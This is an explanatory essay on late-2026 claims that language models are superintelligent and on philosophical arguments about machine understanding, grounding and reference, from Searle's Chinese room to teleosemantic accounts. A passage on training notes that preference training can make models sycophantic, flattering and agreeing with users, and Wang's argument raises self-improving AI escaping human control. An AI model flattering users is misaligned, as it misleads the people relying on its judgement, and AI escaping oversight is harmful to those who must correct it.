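# Superintelligence claims and machine understanding: whether AI systems grasp the world, and how far to defer to them

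## The claims of superintelligence and the three abilities in dispute

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, a definition that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For years people used the word in forecasts, but in November 2026 some of the people who build AI began to apply it to existing language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict text, and engineers usually train them further, by reward, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Critics replied that these systems have no contact with the world, no real insight into why their answers are right, and no ability to reinterpret what they already know. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. It also matters in practice because anyone who uses such a system must decide when to accept its judgement over their own.

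### Musk, LeCun and Wang

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied to a joke about the hypothesis on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in English in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). The singularity is a hypothetical stage at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological development. El Cronista (2026) points out that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence.

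Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied the same day that there is still no "level 5" driving, meaning a car that drives itself under all conditions with no human help. He wrote that most seventeen-year-olds can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, while the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints his reply, which ends by calling this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", and some of the objections that followed. One reader argued that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. Another said that the seventeen-year-old has had seventeen years of training, not twenty hours.

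The second objection is fair, and it greatly weakens the comparison of hours. It also shifts the argument to a subject LeCun might welcome. The teenager spent those seventeen years seeing, reaching, falling over and bumping into things, and one of the matters in dispute is whether a system can do without such experience.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a longer argument that Sunday, which *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes most fully. Wang starts from December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 did extremely well on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. He argues that its hardest problems demand more intellect than most engineers or business people need in their daily tasks. He concludes that models were kept out of ordinary work by a lack of context and practical know-how, not of raw intelligence, and that two years of effort on those shortages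 brought the advances in programming, cybersecurity and independent work. He applies the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis. AI research is much less demanding than proving it, he argues, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, including their own improvement. He says they still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to surpass people in every field.

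Wang meant this as a warning. He doubted that people could keep control of AI that improves itself without limit. He later clarified that "this path is not inevitable", as Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him in a Fortune report also titled *Superintelligence is arriving*.

The argument assumes that intellectual difficulty is a single scale, so that a system able to do the hardest thing on it can do everything below once someone supplies the details. LeCun's examples challenge that assumption. People would rank driving near the bottom of the scale, yet it has given engineers more trouble than school mathematics. Wang could answer that driving only requires plumbing and experimentation. But that would count much of what his critics mean by understanding among the details to be supplied, since knowing what matters in a given situation is know-how and experimentation is contact with the world. The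 two men may agree about what current systems can and cannot do, and disagree about whether the missing part should be called intelligence.

### Rival definitions

Bostrom's definition requires a system to be far better than people in nearly every domain. News reports that week used both looser and stricter definitions. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, defined the word as AI with an intellect beyond human capability, leaving open how far beyond and at what. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* added self-improvement to superiority over the best human minds, and distinguished this from Donald Trump's habit of using "superintelligence" as another word for AI. Forecasters can mean something narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a substantial chance that 2027 will bring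 a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research, or even one that can do all digital tasks, but neither would need to be able to drive. Wang himself wrote of systems a thousand times smarter than people, though no one has a scale for measuring that.

A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system roughly as capable as a person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That standard is based on the labour market, so it includes physical work such as plumbing and leaves out anything nobody pays for.

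A commentary in *Nature* in February 2026 concluded that language models already have general intelligence, judged by the standard of ordinary human ability. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the commentary, which defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means competence across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, unlike a chess program, which is competent in only one. Depth means strong performance within each field. "Sufficient" is judged by the standard we apply to people, so a system need not be perfect or superintelligent.

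A model can meet some of these definitions and fail others without contradiction. Suppose a model proves new theorems, drafts sound contracts and writes working software, but cannot drive a car or load a dishwasher. It has general intelligence by the *Nature* standard, because nobody denies that a person who cannot drive has general intelligence. Whether it meets the standard in OpenAI's charter depends on how much paid work is done at a desk, and it may well fail, since nursing, building, cooking and haulage are not desk work. It also fails Bostrom's test, unless "intellect" is taken to exclude driving and loading dishwashers. If it can also run an AI laboratory's research, it is a superintelligence in the narrower of the forecasters' two senses.

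Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same thing in older disputes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that language models understand language the way people do, while LeCun has said that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reads these as judgements on different facets of intelligence, with Hinton judging behaviour and LeCun judging reasoning and planning, and suggests that separate words for each facet would resolve much of the disagreement. That is probably right, but Hinton and LeCun would still disagree about whether the models understand anything.

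### Whether tests of behaviour are circular

Salvaggio, a critic of AI, thinks the *Nature* commentary goes wrong before it gets to any threshold. He traces its conclusion to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. When Alan Turing proposed a test of that sort in 1950, nobody had built a machine to pass it. Since then, Salvaggio argues, the industry has made producing the outward signs of thought a design goal for language models, so judging the models by those signs is circular. He would rather say that a model behaves *as if* it knew the law. He does not conclude that the models are useless, and he makes an exception for programming because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

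Salvaggio's target is really behaviourism. Functionalism, as philosophers generally use the word, is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. That role includes what causes the state and how it affects other states inside the system, so a functionalist could attribute different mental states to two machines with identical outputs. Nguyen likewise says that behaviourists attribute understanding based on observable competence, while functionalists also consider how the internal states are organised. A functionalist can therefore accept Salvaggio's complaint about tests and look inside the network. How much of the complaint remains depends on what engineers train these systems to do.

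### How engineers make a language model

Developers start with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random, and an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It then receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half, about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, and close to zero when *p* is close to one. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would have lowered the penalty and changes the weights accordingly. This process is repeated over trillions of tokens.

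The training target does not include grammar, truth or physics. Any regularity that improves prediction will lower the penalty, whether it is a spelling habit, a stock phrase or the way a falling object behaves. We cannot tell from the target which of these a given network has learned.

The resulting model continues text plausibly, but plausible text isn't necessarily helpful, so developers train the model further with rewards. In one form of this training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its score becomes the reward, and the language model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the human judges by checking the final result or running the code, and training then makes successful attempts more likely.

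The model's weights stop changing when the developer releases it. What a user tells the model is available to it only as text in that conversation, and doesn't affect the next one unless the surrounding software, called the harness, stores notes and feeds them back. The model also uses tools through text. It writes a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search or a calculation, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. For images, developers add a component that turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers in the same form as those for tokens, and they train the whole system on pictures and words together.

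Because a model's weights and tools are separate, "the AI" may mean several things. *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from psychology, philosophy and computer science, distinguishes three kinds of system. A trained system is the frozen model. An embedded system is the model with tools, a database or a person's instructions to draw on. A distributed system is the model and the person together. According to Giella, Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude through the proof, so a claim about the intelligence behind it could be about Claude, Claude with its tools, or Claude and Alpöge together. Musk does not specify which in his post.

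Salvaggio's charge holds for conversation, because training on human preferences rewards whatever impresses the judges. Chen and colleagues count sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, among the behaviours that can hide a lack of understanding. An impressive conversation is therefore weak evidence of understanding. The charge applies less to proofs and programs. Text that merely looks like a proof fails a strict check, and the solution to a previously unsolved problem cannot have been in the training text. Neither point settles what the success is evidence of.

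### What understanding adds to performance

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of a test right, while EQUATION gets 76 per cent because its formula ignores air resistance. Which program understands falling objects better?

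Someone who equates understanding with the score has to choose LOOK-UP. Most people resist that answer, and Chen and colleagues describe two accounts of understanding they might be relying on. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists in what is inside the system, and EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time while LOOK-UP contains only a list. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what the system can do across a wider range of questions than one test covers, and LOOK-UP can't answer questions about times that are not in its table.

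Each account has a known weakness. A person's brain might encode Newton's law while the person habitually misapplies it, and few would say that person understands it. Good performance can also occur without understanding, especially once developers optimise for a particular test, because high scores then stop being good evidence of the general ability. Hybrid accounts combine elements of both, and the everyday notion is probably one of these. On that notion, a person understands a subject when they grasp how its parts depend on one another well enough to explain it and handle changed cases. If the experiment moves to the Moon, for example, EQUATION needs one new number, while LOOK-UP needs a new table of times measured there.

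One can add further requirements to either account. An *etiological* requirement is that the inner model or the ability came about through the right causal connection with the thing understood. A *phenomenological* requirement concerns experience, as when a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. Chen and colleagues take no side among these views. They argue that a fact can constitute understanding on one account and be only indirect evidence of it on another, and that people who leave their account unstated will talk past each other. That seems right, and it describes the exchange between Musk and LeCun fairly well.

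### Grounding, insight and reconstrual

The critics' complaints come down to three abilities, and the falling object can illustrate all of them.

**Grounding** is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. If LOOK-UP's table came from dropping real stones, its entries are about stones, whereas the same digits typed at random would be about nothing, even if they all happened to match. The framework therefore treats grounding as etiological, meaning that it depends on where the symbol or state came from. The dispute is over how direct the connection must be. No one alive has met Napoleon, yet people refer to him through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Some philosophers hold that language models are at the end of such chains, since people who had seen and eaten strawberries wrote the text about strawberries. Others say the system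 must itself perceive and act, or must intend to communicate.

**Insight** means reaching a solution by seeing the problem differently, in a way that makes clear why the solution works. A student can use ½*gt*² for years to predict how far a dropped object falls without knowing where the half or the square comes from. Then she draws speed against time. The speed climbs steadily from zero to *gt*, and the distance is the area under the line, a triangle with base *t*, height *gt* and therefore area ½*gt*². Her predictions are no better than before, but unlike EQUATION, which has only the formula, she can now say why they are right and knows what to do when the object starts with a push.

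**Reconstrual** is broader than insight. A construal is the way someone represents a situation, including what they think is there, what they think matters, and what they think they can do. To reconstrue is to replace that representation with a different one, even when it is one's own and has worked well until now. If EQUATION is given the time a feather takes to fall, it returns the distance a stone would fall in that time. The arithmetic is correct, but the mistake was to treat the case as one of gravity alone when the air matters more, and nothing in the program could reveal that. Every insight involves a reconstrual, but a doctor who drops a diagnosis that no longer fits has reconstrued the case even if she doesn't yet have a better one.

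A system can have some of these three abilities without the others. A thermostat has a direct causal connection with room temperature but no insight into heat. Understanding a subject also does not guarantee the ability to revise that understanding, as the history of science often shows. Chen and colleagues describe understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and reconstrual is a change in that relation over time. This raises a difficulty for language models that people do not face in the same form. A model's weights are frozen, so any new way of seeing things it reaches during a conversation exists in the conversation's text. Whether this counts as reconstrual may depend on whether one is judging the trained system or the embedded one.

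### Evidence that could settle each question

For someone who thinks grounding consists partly in a causal history, a test score is little evidence of it. The relevant facts are whether the system was trained on text alone or also on pictures, sensor data and the results of its own actions. Whether an indirect connection to the world, through human writers, is enough is then a philosophical question. Experiments and inspection of the network can still help by showing whether its internal states vary with the things they are supposedly about and whether those states affect what it does.

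Insight is hard to test because the same correct answer can come from memory, from trying a great many possibilities, or from seeing why it is correct. Experimenters can partly separate these by changing the problem so that the remembered solution fails but the underlying reason still applies. Researchers who look inside the network can check whether the explanation it gives matches the computation that produced the answer. For a new theorem, mathematicians can also read the proof for its idea as well as its validity. A formal proof, written so that a small program can verify every step, guarantees only validity. Even in people, the feeling of having understood something is poor evidence that they have.

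Reconstrual hardly shows up in tests made of separate questions whose terms are fixed in advance. An experimenter needs a task in which the natural first reading is wrong and evidence of the error appears midway, or an unfamiliar environment whose rules and goal the system must discover. Records of AI agents doing practical work are also useful, because real assignments often rest on a mistaken premise that nobody has pointed out. These records are confounded when a person points out the mistake, because the distributed system has then reconstrued its task but the model may only have followed an instruction.

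## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine's words can mean anything to it

Decades before anyone built a fluent language model, philosophers asked whether a computer's words could mean anything to it. John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Both assumed that the computer performs perfectly, so better performance would not answer either of them. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed an argument about an octopus and, unlike Searle and Harnad, predicted what a system without meaning would get wrong.

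### Searle's Chinese room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English, which he can. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes with those in the book and passes back whatever shapes the rules prescribe, and to the people outside these are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still understands no Chinese. In later work he set the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

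1. A program works on symbols only by their shape.
2. A mind has contents, which means that its thoughts are about things.
3. Working on symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to give a computer a mind.

Searle uses the room to support premise 3. He was writing about programs of the 1970s that answered questions about short stories, but the argument applies equally to a language model. A person could work out the model's next token on paper, using only arithmetic, without knowing what any of the tokens meant.

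Searle discussed several replies in the same article. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the writing and his notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

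Some defenders of the reply answer that a complex enough memorised routine could support a second mind in the man's head, one that understands Chinese and that he knows nothing about. Searle found this absurd and said that it assumed what was in dispute. He was right that nobody had shown there would be a second mind, but he also needed a premise that he didn't defend, that any understanding in the man's head would have to be the man's own.

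Our intuitions about Searle's Chinese room may be unreliable. A model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two hundred billion arithmetic operations to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A man who did one operation every second would take more than six thousand years to produce one token. Speed makes no difference to Searle's logic, but it does mean that the man with a book we picture is nothing like the system in question.

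The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things around it. Searle pointed out that anyone who says this concedes that a program alone is not enough for understanding. He also thought that adding a robot body wouldn't help. The camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, so he would not see what was in front of the robot. He wouldn't know that these symbols came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he passed out moved the robot's arms.

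Searle accepted that a machine can think, since he regarded the brain as one. He said that anything else that thinks must have causal powers equal to the brain's. But he never specified those powers, so nobody can check whether a given computer has them.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad asked a narrower question. People can read meaning into a computer's symbols, so how could the symbols mean something to the system itself? Philosophers call this *intrinsic* meaning, because it doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Harnad's illustration is someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every string of characters leads to another string of characters, and the search never arrives at anything but characters. For a language model, the argument runs:

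1. A system that has only symbols can explain a symbol only by means of other symbols.
2. A chain of symbols that explain one another gives none of them meaning unless some of them get their meaning in another way.
3. A model that learns from text alone has only symbols.
4. Therefore, its symbols have no meaning for the model itself.

Harnad proposed solving this by giving some of the words meaning through the senses and action, in a process he calls category learning. For example, a learner that has to eat some kinds of mushroom and leave others alone gradually learns, by trial and error, to detect the features that distinguish the edible ones. Once it can act correctly towards each kind, it can easily attach a name to the category. It can then learn further words from descriptions alone. In Harnad's 1990 example, someone who has already learned "horse" and "stripes" can learn that a zebra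 is a striped horse and recognise one at first sight.

Few words need to get their meaning directly rather than from definitions. *Vector Grounding?*, a 2023 blog post by Harnad, cites his group's work on dictionaries, which found that about a thousand words are enough to define all the others. Those thousand words can't also get their meaning from definitions, because the definitions would then be circular.

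One reply is that language models don't use symbols in the old sense. They represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training places words that people use in similar contexts near each other, so the numbers aren't arbitrary in the way the shape of the word "dog" is. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this makes no difference, because a vector that relates only to other vectors is no more connected to actual dogs than the word is. Harnad agrees, but his reason is that he regards vector algebra as just another way of manipulating symbols.

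A correspondent suggested to Harnad that language models get their grounding through other people's experience, much as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad answered that blind people understand what the sighted tell them by drawing on their own direct experience of many other things, whereas a language model has no such experience. This seems right about blind people, but whether it is right about reference depends on whether each speaker needs direct experience of their own, which Harnad assumes and some of his opponents deny.

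Coelho Mollo and Millière also object to Harnad's solution. They argue that linking the word "football" to stored sights of a ball and stored movements of kicking only ties one representation to another, and doesn't explain what makes the stored sights about footballs. Harnad would say that they have misdescribed the link. He means the capacity to recognise and handle footballs, which is a relation to the balls themselves. That answers the objection as they state it, but he still has to explain why this capacity makes the word about footballs rather than the patterns of light they reflect.

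The proposed solution is a version of the robot reply, so Searle's answer to that reply should apply to it too. Harnad thinks it doesn't, because sensing is a physical process, not a step in a program. A man who only follows rules for manipulating symbols could not carry out that process, so the Chinese room does not describe a robot that senses things.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller begin with a definition. Let *E* be the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to get across. Meaning is then a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use expression *e* to convey intent *i*. To understand *e* is to recover *i* from it. When a dinner guest says "It's cold in here", for example, her host understands her if he works out that she would like the window shut. The window,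 the cold and her wish are all outside language. The argument is then short:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and the intents concern things outside language.
2. A system that trains only on the form of language gets the expressions and nothing else.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.
4. Therefore, a system that trains only on form can't learn meaning.

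In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it becomes extremely good at predicting each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of them itself. It can keep up small talk indefinitely, but Bender and Koller thought a new kind of request would expose it, such as one for help building a coconut catapult or fending off an angry bear with only a couple of sticks.

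This has not held up as a prediction about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current models often give plausible answers to questions of this sort, so they retell the story with an octopus that nobody ever detects. The retelling protects the argument from this evidence, but it removes the octopus's failure, which in the original was a sign that it lacked meaning. Readers then have only their intuition to go on, as they do with the Chinese room.

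Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks, because the form of language partly reflects what people use it for. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that sentences often mirror the events they describe. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists the coming, seeing and conquering in the order they happened, and an *if* clause shows that one situation depends on another. People also write down what they want, why they want it and what happened when they asked for it. A system that finds these regularities hasn't seen an intent, but it has much more evidence to draw on than the premise suggests.

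Premise 2 is also out of date, because commercial models no longer train on text alone. Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to systems trained only on form, and they allowed that a system might learn meaning from other data insofar as the data represent what speakers intend. Their argument therefore does not apply to these models as it stands, although one could ask how much of a speaker's intent a captioned picture represents.

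The octopus story's definition of meaning is probably its most durable part. If meaning something requires an intention to communicate, then a system with no intentions means nothing, however it was built. But the story doesn't show which systems have intentions. It also leaves open the more modest question of whether a model's words refer to anything, regardless of what the model intends, if anything.

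### Meaning from a concept's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, reject the assumption that a word needs a referent to have a meaning. People understand "unicorn" even though it has no referent. They defend a *conceptual role* theory, on which a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts in the same mind. Having the concept of checkmate, for instance, means connecting it in the right ways with kings, threats, escape and the end of the game. On this theory, if a network's internal states relate to one another in similar ways, the network has captured an important part of what the words mean.

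On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the circular definitions in Harnad's dictionary are not a problem, because a rich enough set of relations *is* the meaning. So nobody can tell whether a model's words mean anything to it from how it was built or what it learned from. Answering Searle's question requires research into how the model's internal states relate to each other.

The standard difficulty for the theory comes from Hilary Putnam, who in the 1970s imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up. Before chemistry, people on both planets would have used "water" in the same way and held the same beliefs about it. Yet Putnam thought their words were about different liquids. If he was right, a word's role doesn't determine what it refers to.

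Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the theory that role determines meaning for logical words such as "and", whose meaning consists entirely of the inferences they allow. They deny that it works for words about things, because matching structures are too easy to find. If a thousand points in a network mirrored the layout of a thousand cities, they would mirror anything else with that layout equally well. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this and still claim that role supplies much of a word's meaning, but they would need another theory for the rest.

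### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Putnam's example suggests externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's head. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that externalism supports the view that language models' words can refer.

Saul Kripke gave one of the best-known arguments that people can use a name to refer to someone they have never met and cannot correctly describe. Many people believe only one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind actually discovered them. When these people credit Peano with the axioms, they are saying something false about Peano rather than something true about Dedekind, because the name "Peano" reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano.

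Mandelkern and Linzen are among those who place language models at the end of the chains of use that link words to things. They argue that people wrote the strings in a model's training data with words that already referred to things, whereas an ant's marks in the sand are accidental. Most people who use Peano's name couldn't recognize him, yet they still refer to him. If a model can refer with the same words people use, Harnad's demand that words be grounded directly in each speaker is too strong, at least as a condition on reference.

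The weak point is the link between the last person in the chain and the model. Kripke said that someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If I give the name "Napoleon" to my pet aardvark, I have broken the chain. Whether a language model can continue the chain depends on what this condition requires. If it requires a real intention, we are back with Bender and Koller's question. If it requires only a settled practice of using words as other speakers do, a model meets it about as thoroughly as anything could, since training consists largely in matching what other speakers wrote. Kripke was thinking about people, who have both the intention and the practice, so we can't tell from his examples which one is needed.

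### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a tie to the world that doesn't depend on a model's intentions. They ask whether the vectors inside a model could be about dogs or rainstorms even if no person were there to interpret them. They think the debate has suffered because people use "grounding" for at least five different connections:

| Sense of grounding | What it connects "dog" to | What remains unexplained |
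|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | How the connection comes about |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements to do with dogs | What makes those be about dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | How any of the words reach beyond language |
| Communicative | A meaning that two speakers settle on in conversation | How the speakers' own thoughts got their meaning |
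| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge | What makes the stored facts be about dogs |

They hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's original question. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, so they presuppose that something already has a meaning. For instance, a chatbot that looks up answers in a database is "grounded" in the epistemic sense, which is how software companies often use the word, but the database contains only more symbols.

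*The Vector Grounding Problem* bases its account of referential grounding on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what an internal state is about by the function that evolution or learning gave it. The version published in February 2026 requires that a system's internal states stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world and that they have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information.

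The causal condition requires more than a correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't represent fire to the chimney. A state can represent something only if a system uses the information it carries. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and later stages of processing use their activity to work out the shapes of objects.

The condition about history is meant to explain error. A state that represents something can misrepresent it, and correlation alone can't account for this. Smoke is correlated with fire, but smoke without fire is not an error. Biologists and philosophers often explain a thing's function by what past versions of it did that caused it to survive. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept animals with hearts alive to have offspring, so a heart that fails to pump is defective. Likewise,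 the edge cells have the function of detecting edges because evolution kept them for doing so. When they respond to an edge that isn't there, as in certain visual illusions, they misrepresent the scene.

### An internal state for a city

Suppose a model learned from text written up to 2021, and a certain pattern of activity occurs in it whenever it processes text about the capital of Kazakhstan. Suppose also that the model uses this pattern to answer questions about the city's climate, its distance from Almaty, or what to pack for a visit in January. Researchers would have to inspect real networks to find out whether they contain such patterns.

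The causal condition is easy to meet. The city has bitterly cold winters, residents, meteorologists and travel writers wrote about them, and training on this text shaped the pattern. The connection is indirect, but most people also know about the city indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which people can talk about even though hardly anyone has encountered it.

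The condition about history is harder to meet, because training on text rewards a model only for predicting the next token. If travel writers usually got the climate wrong, a model that repeated their mistake would score better than one that corrected it. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's *proximate* function and ask whether the model could also acquire an *ultimate* function that involves the world.

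Their main answer is that later training can supply one. Suppose developers show raters two answers about a January visit, one recommending a heavy coat and the other a light jacket, and ask which is more accurate. The raters choose the heavy coat. Training on such verdicts strengthens states that carry correct information about the city's winters. Those states persist *because* they carry that information, which, on the teleosemantic theory, gives them the function of carrying it.

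Under this theory, the model can also be wrong. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. If the model is asked what the capital is called today and answers "Nur-Sultan", its answer is a false statement about a real city. That seems the natural way to describe it, and we'd say the same of a traveller who gave that answer after being out of touch since 2021.

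But suppose the raters share a false belief about the city. Training will then favour the answer they believe, so perhaps the state's function was always to track what raters think rather than what is true of the city. The two usually coincide, and selection can't distinguish between them when they do. Teleosemantics faced versions of this problem long before language models, such as whether a frog's visual system represents flies or just small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries matter less once we treat representation as a scientific notion justified by its role in explaining behaviour. That may be an adequate answer for frogs, but it is less satisfying for language models, because a model that tracks the truth and one that tracks its raters' opinions would behave differently in exactly the cases where people most need the model to be right.

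They argue more tentatively that prediction alone might sometimes be enough. Someone predicting the next move in a record of a board game benefits from tracking the board, because the rules determine which moves are legal. Selecting for good predictions may therefore favour states that track the board. Researchers can test this claim with experiments on world models. The argument is weaker for text about a city, because no rule forces people to write the truth about it.

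### Objections from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed attack on this theory is *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2023), by Florin Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest. It replies to the 2025 revision of the paper, despite the journal issue's earlier date. Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection and asks what it selects for. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the world corrects the frog. With a language model, a person reads some text, compares it with her own beliefs and gives a verdict, which reaches the model as a number. Cojocariu says the model only borrows the rater's connection to the world.

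This describes training on human preferences well, and it fits the worry about raters who share a false belief. It fits less well when the reward comes from running a model's code, because that reward depends on what the code does, whatever anyone thinks of it. People wrote the tests, but people also build the mazes in which psychologists train rats. Cojocariu could still rely on the other half of his contrast, that the frog has something at stake and the model doesn't. That is a different objection, and he would need to explain why a system must have something at stake, as a frog that can starve does, for its states to be about a fly.

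Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but nothing comparable happens in a language model when a fire goes out, because fires affected its weights only through text that people wrote long ago. He imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" and "fresh air" soon changes, because going outside would kill them, but the model still recommends a walk in the fresh air to anyone who wants to relax.

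The story shows a real weakness in a system with frozen weights, but it doesn't show that the model's words refer to nothing. Advice to step outside is terrible on Mars because it is about going outside, and a state can be out of date only if it is about something that has changed. The story is also only about the trained model on its own. A harness that fed it readings from the settlement's sensors would give it some of the coupling Cojocariu wants, though he would presumably say the readings were only more text.

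In another passage he compares photographs with AI-generated images. A photograph of a cat preserves the structure of the scene and was caused by a real cat, yet he says it doesn't refer to the cat. A generated image may look the same though no particular cat caused it, and he thinks language models are like the generated image. But he has already granted that the causal chain from the world to the model is real, which makes the photograph the better comparison. And Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a thing must use the information it carries in order to represent, which a photograph doesn't do.

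These arguments rest on a different idea of grounding. Cojocariu thinks it consists in an organism's experience of things that matter to it, and that language only coordinates with this experience. He concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that had merely mastered language very well. If grounding means this, Coelho Mollo and Millière are writing about something else, but they could make the same objection to him.

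Other critics think that Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory counts too many things as representations. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, their 2026 post for the Brains Blog, restates their view that representation depends on whether selection favoured a state for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller for just that reason, and asked what the difference was. Another, Wolfgang Stegemann, said that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Kryszak's challenge is fair, but Stegemann's isn't, because the two philosophers do not claim that models understand anything. They can accept that quite simple devices represent things, as long as representing something is a modest achievement.

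Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé are more critical of language models. In a 2025 paper, they argue that the models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem, getting good results without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the arrows between them. In their scheme, an arrow for experience leads from human beings to the world, whereas language models operate on content that people have already produced. They call the models epistemically parasitic on people. The formalism makes this difference precise, but it can't show that this indirect connection to the world leaves the models' words without reference, a claim Mandelkern and Linzen would dispute.

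In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, his December 2025 reply to them, Harnad agrees that the models lack grounding but considers the diagnosis too gentle. People also learn most of their words from other people, he says, but this isn't parasitic because they build on categories they have learned directly. Language models have no such foundation, so he calls what they do cheating, with a superhuman set of crib notes. He also thinks the arrow for experience covers too little, because a grounded system must be able to do things with the objects it receives input from and names.

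Harnad adds that a source of information does not need grounding to teach someone who has it. A dictionary understands nothing, yet a reader who already knows enough words can learn new ones from it, and he says the same is true of a language model. So even if he is entirely right about the models, what they tell people may still be true and meaningful to those people.

### Whether images and robot bodies settle the matter

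The original complaint was that models had only text. Many current models also accept pictures, and some control robots. None of the main parties thinks that a camera is enough for a model's words to mean anything to it, but they disagree about why.

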